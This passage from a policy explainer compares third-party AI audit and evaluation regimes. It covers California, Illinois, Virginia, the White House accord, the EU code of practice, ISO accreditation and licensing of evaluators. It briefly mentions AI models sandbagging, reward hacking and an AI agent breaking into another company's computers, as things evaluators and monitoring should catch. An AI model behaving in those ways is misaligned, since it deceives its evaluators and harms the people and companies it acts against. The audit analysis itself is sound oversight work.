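| A member of the team used to work at the company | The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role there in the subject of the audit |

The job-offer rule would forbid the lucrative offer in Bak-Coleman's invented example. But an auditor could still start working at the audited company within days of finishing the audit, because the final law omits the 12-month waiting period that an earlier draft included.

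Auditors must also describe the limits of their work, including anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gap in their access. This makes part of what Apollo Research calls meta-transparency a legal duty. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report the auditor's misconduct to the authorities. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer a case to the attorney general.

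Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and the contents of reports. If one breaks the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, and their profession has experience disciplining its members. But the rules for accountants were not written to test whether someone can recognise a model that is sandbagging.

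The word "covered" matters a great deal to smaller evaluators because it limits which audits require registration. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates AB 1405 by saying it bans unregistered firms from conducting "an AI audit". A firm that counts how often the bank's chatbot gives the wrong overdraft fee would not normally need to register. It might have to if the bank also asked it to assess controls the bank needs to comply with a California law.

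### Illinois, Virginia and New York

Illinois went further than California. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording, says the act also has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results. There are only a few large frontier developers and they are well known, so a missing audit report would be easy to notice, which avoids one of New York City's main problems. The audits could still be poor, and developers may have to hire auditors before California has worked out how to recognise a competent one.

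Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how to license auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices, including how they use outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says New York State has a similar framework. The report argues that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators for SB 53's approach to work. One co-author works at Transluce, which would probably benefit if it did, but the shortage of evaluators is well documented elsewhere.

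### The White House accord

The main federal commitment is the voluntary, two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company sets up internal controls, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

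The third layer concerns a company's controls, so an outside test of a model's abilities would not be enough to satisfy it. The evaluator would also have to check, for instance, whether the company's monitoring catches an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers.

The accord on AI development that Trump said top tech firms had signed creates no new legal requirements, though he called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised to. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested a committee of about ten people. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation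 and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the more specific criticism that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and then writes a favourable report on controls it helped to design. AB 1405 will forbid auditors from assessing their own work in covered audits, but the accord has no such rule.

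Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain if developers had to hire accredited assessors, but the gap is real. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work, none of which has to favour accredited firms. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt such rules themselves, though they would be writing the rules for their own assessors.

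### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and those that don't must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

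Under that chapter, developers should have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the external test if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip the test if it looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none who qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, developers may need the second exception fairly often.

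The developer selects the evaluator, using criteria that must cover expertise in the risk and in testing models, information security, and willingness to protect confidential material. The code does not require accreditation.

After a model's release, developers should also give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. A developer's disclosure policy may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 set no deadline for approving a report, so the code is a clear improvement for this kind of testing.

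The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them, including by fines, from 2 August 2026. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The developer would not choose the evaluator and would risk a penalty for refusing it. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

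### What accreditation covers

A law that requires a competent evaluator needs some way to recognise one. Other industries use accreditation, in which a national body such as UKAS in Britain examines an organisation and confirms that it is competent and impartial in a particular kind of work. The relevant international standard depends on the work:

| Standard | Whose work it covers | What that might be at the bank |
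|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Measuring how often the chatbot states the wrong fee |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining the installed chatbot and judging whether it meets set requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Certifying one version of the chatbot, if a suitable standard existed |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Certifying the bank's management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001 |
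| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people | Examining someone who wants to qualify as an AI auditor |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. A certifier accredited to this standard has shown that it can audit how a company manages AI. A buyer who sees only the word "accredited" could easily assume that the certifier has also shown it can test a chatbot, which the accreditation does not cover.

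ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest fit for evaluators. A laboratory has to train its staff, show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records that allow someone to repeat the work. Assessors visit and watch the staff carry out tests. These requirements would prevent some ordinary mistakes in AI testing, such as using an old answer key or failing to record the model version. The standard also requires control of the test environment, so an assessor might have asked how Irregular knew its test machines were offline.

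Accreditation applies only to the tests listed in its scope. A laboratory could be accredited for scoring answers to fixed questions and have no skill in elicitation or in spotting reward hacking. It could also run a saturated benchmark correctly and learn nothing about the best models. The accreditation body needs its own experts to notice such problems, and they would come from the same small group that developers and evaluators are already trying to hire from. Because methods change quickly, some accreditation bodies grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update an approved type of method without applying again but requires the body to trust the laboratory's judgement more.

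A laboratory can be accredited without being a third party. A manufacturer's own laboratory can hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation if it can show that it protects its work from commercial pressure. In principle, an AI developer's internal testing team could be accredited on the same terms.

Comparisons between laboratories would reveal more about skill. In other fields, organisers send the same sample to several laboratories and see which get the right answer. For AI, they could plant 20 faults in a copy of a chatbot and send it to five evaluators. If four found at least 15 faults and the fifth found four, a buyer would have good reason to avoid the fifth, whatever certificates it held. Each round would need new faults, and the results would reveal little about how well an evaluator would work inside a frontier developer, where nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

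### Making AI assurance a profession

A profession can set standards for individual evaluators and expel members, whereas accreditation applies to organisations. In its 2025 roadmap, the British government set aside product certification and chose to start with individuals. It proposed that a group of professional and standards bodies write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance needs. Certification or registration of individual practitioners could come later. This order makes sense because an exam is of little use until there is agreement on what candidates should know.

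Virginia's possible licences would go further, because a licence can bar unqualified people from the work. AB 1405 also bars people, but based on registration and conduct, without testing their skill.

Accountants are already adapting their existing services. Desai describes a joint offering from the American Institute of CPAs and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls over areas such as security, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Pairing accountants with technical testers seems more realistic than expecting one person to have both kinds of expertise. Quarterly tests also suit a changing system better than an annual certificate does, but a bank that rewrites its chatbot's instructions just after a test could still have an untested system for almost three months.

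The main argument for making AI evaluation a licensed profession is that evaluators would have more to lose by signing a false report. An accountant who signs one risks a licence and a career, while an AI evaluator mostly risks a reputation. The main argument against it, for now, is that people who are good at testing frontier models have come from machine learning, security and biology, often with no qualification in assurance. An early exam that tested mostly procedure could exclude them and admit people who run weak tests but document them well. A sensible first version would license the person who signs the conclusion and let them bring in specialists, as ISAE 3000 already allows.

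### The legal standing of a voluntary pilot

None of these regimes treats a voluntary pilot as proof that an AI system is safe or lawful. How much it counts depends on the regime:

| Regime | Standing of a voluntary pilot |
|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | None, unless it is also an independent bias audit that meets the city's rules and the employer publishes a summary |
| California, SB 813 | It satisfies no duty, because the law imposes no duty to have an audit; the clause on lawsuits applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under the law |
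| California, AB 1405 | A performance test is usually not a covered audit; from 2029, a pilot that assesses controls needed to comply with state law requires a registered auditor |
| Illinois, SB 315 | It can replace a frontier developer's annual audit only if it meets the act's requirements for that audit |
| White House accord | A developer could offer it as its external assessment if it examined the company's controls, but this has no legal effect |
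| EU code of practice | It can form part of a signatory's evidence if the evaluator qualifies and the test covers a systemic risk |
| Accreditation | The result counts as accredited only if the evaluator holds accreditation for that particular test |

The bank is a deployer, so the frontier-developer rules in Illinois, the accord and the European code do not apply to its chatbot. They may still affect what the bank can learn about the underlying model. If the developer publishes an annual audit or an outside evaluation, the bank can read it before signing a contract.

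The bank's own pilot can still be ordinary evidence in a dispute. If a customer sues over a disclosed balance, the bank can use the pilot report to argue that it took reasonable care before the launch, while the customer's lawyer can use it to ask why the bank launched a chatbot with a known fault.
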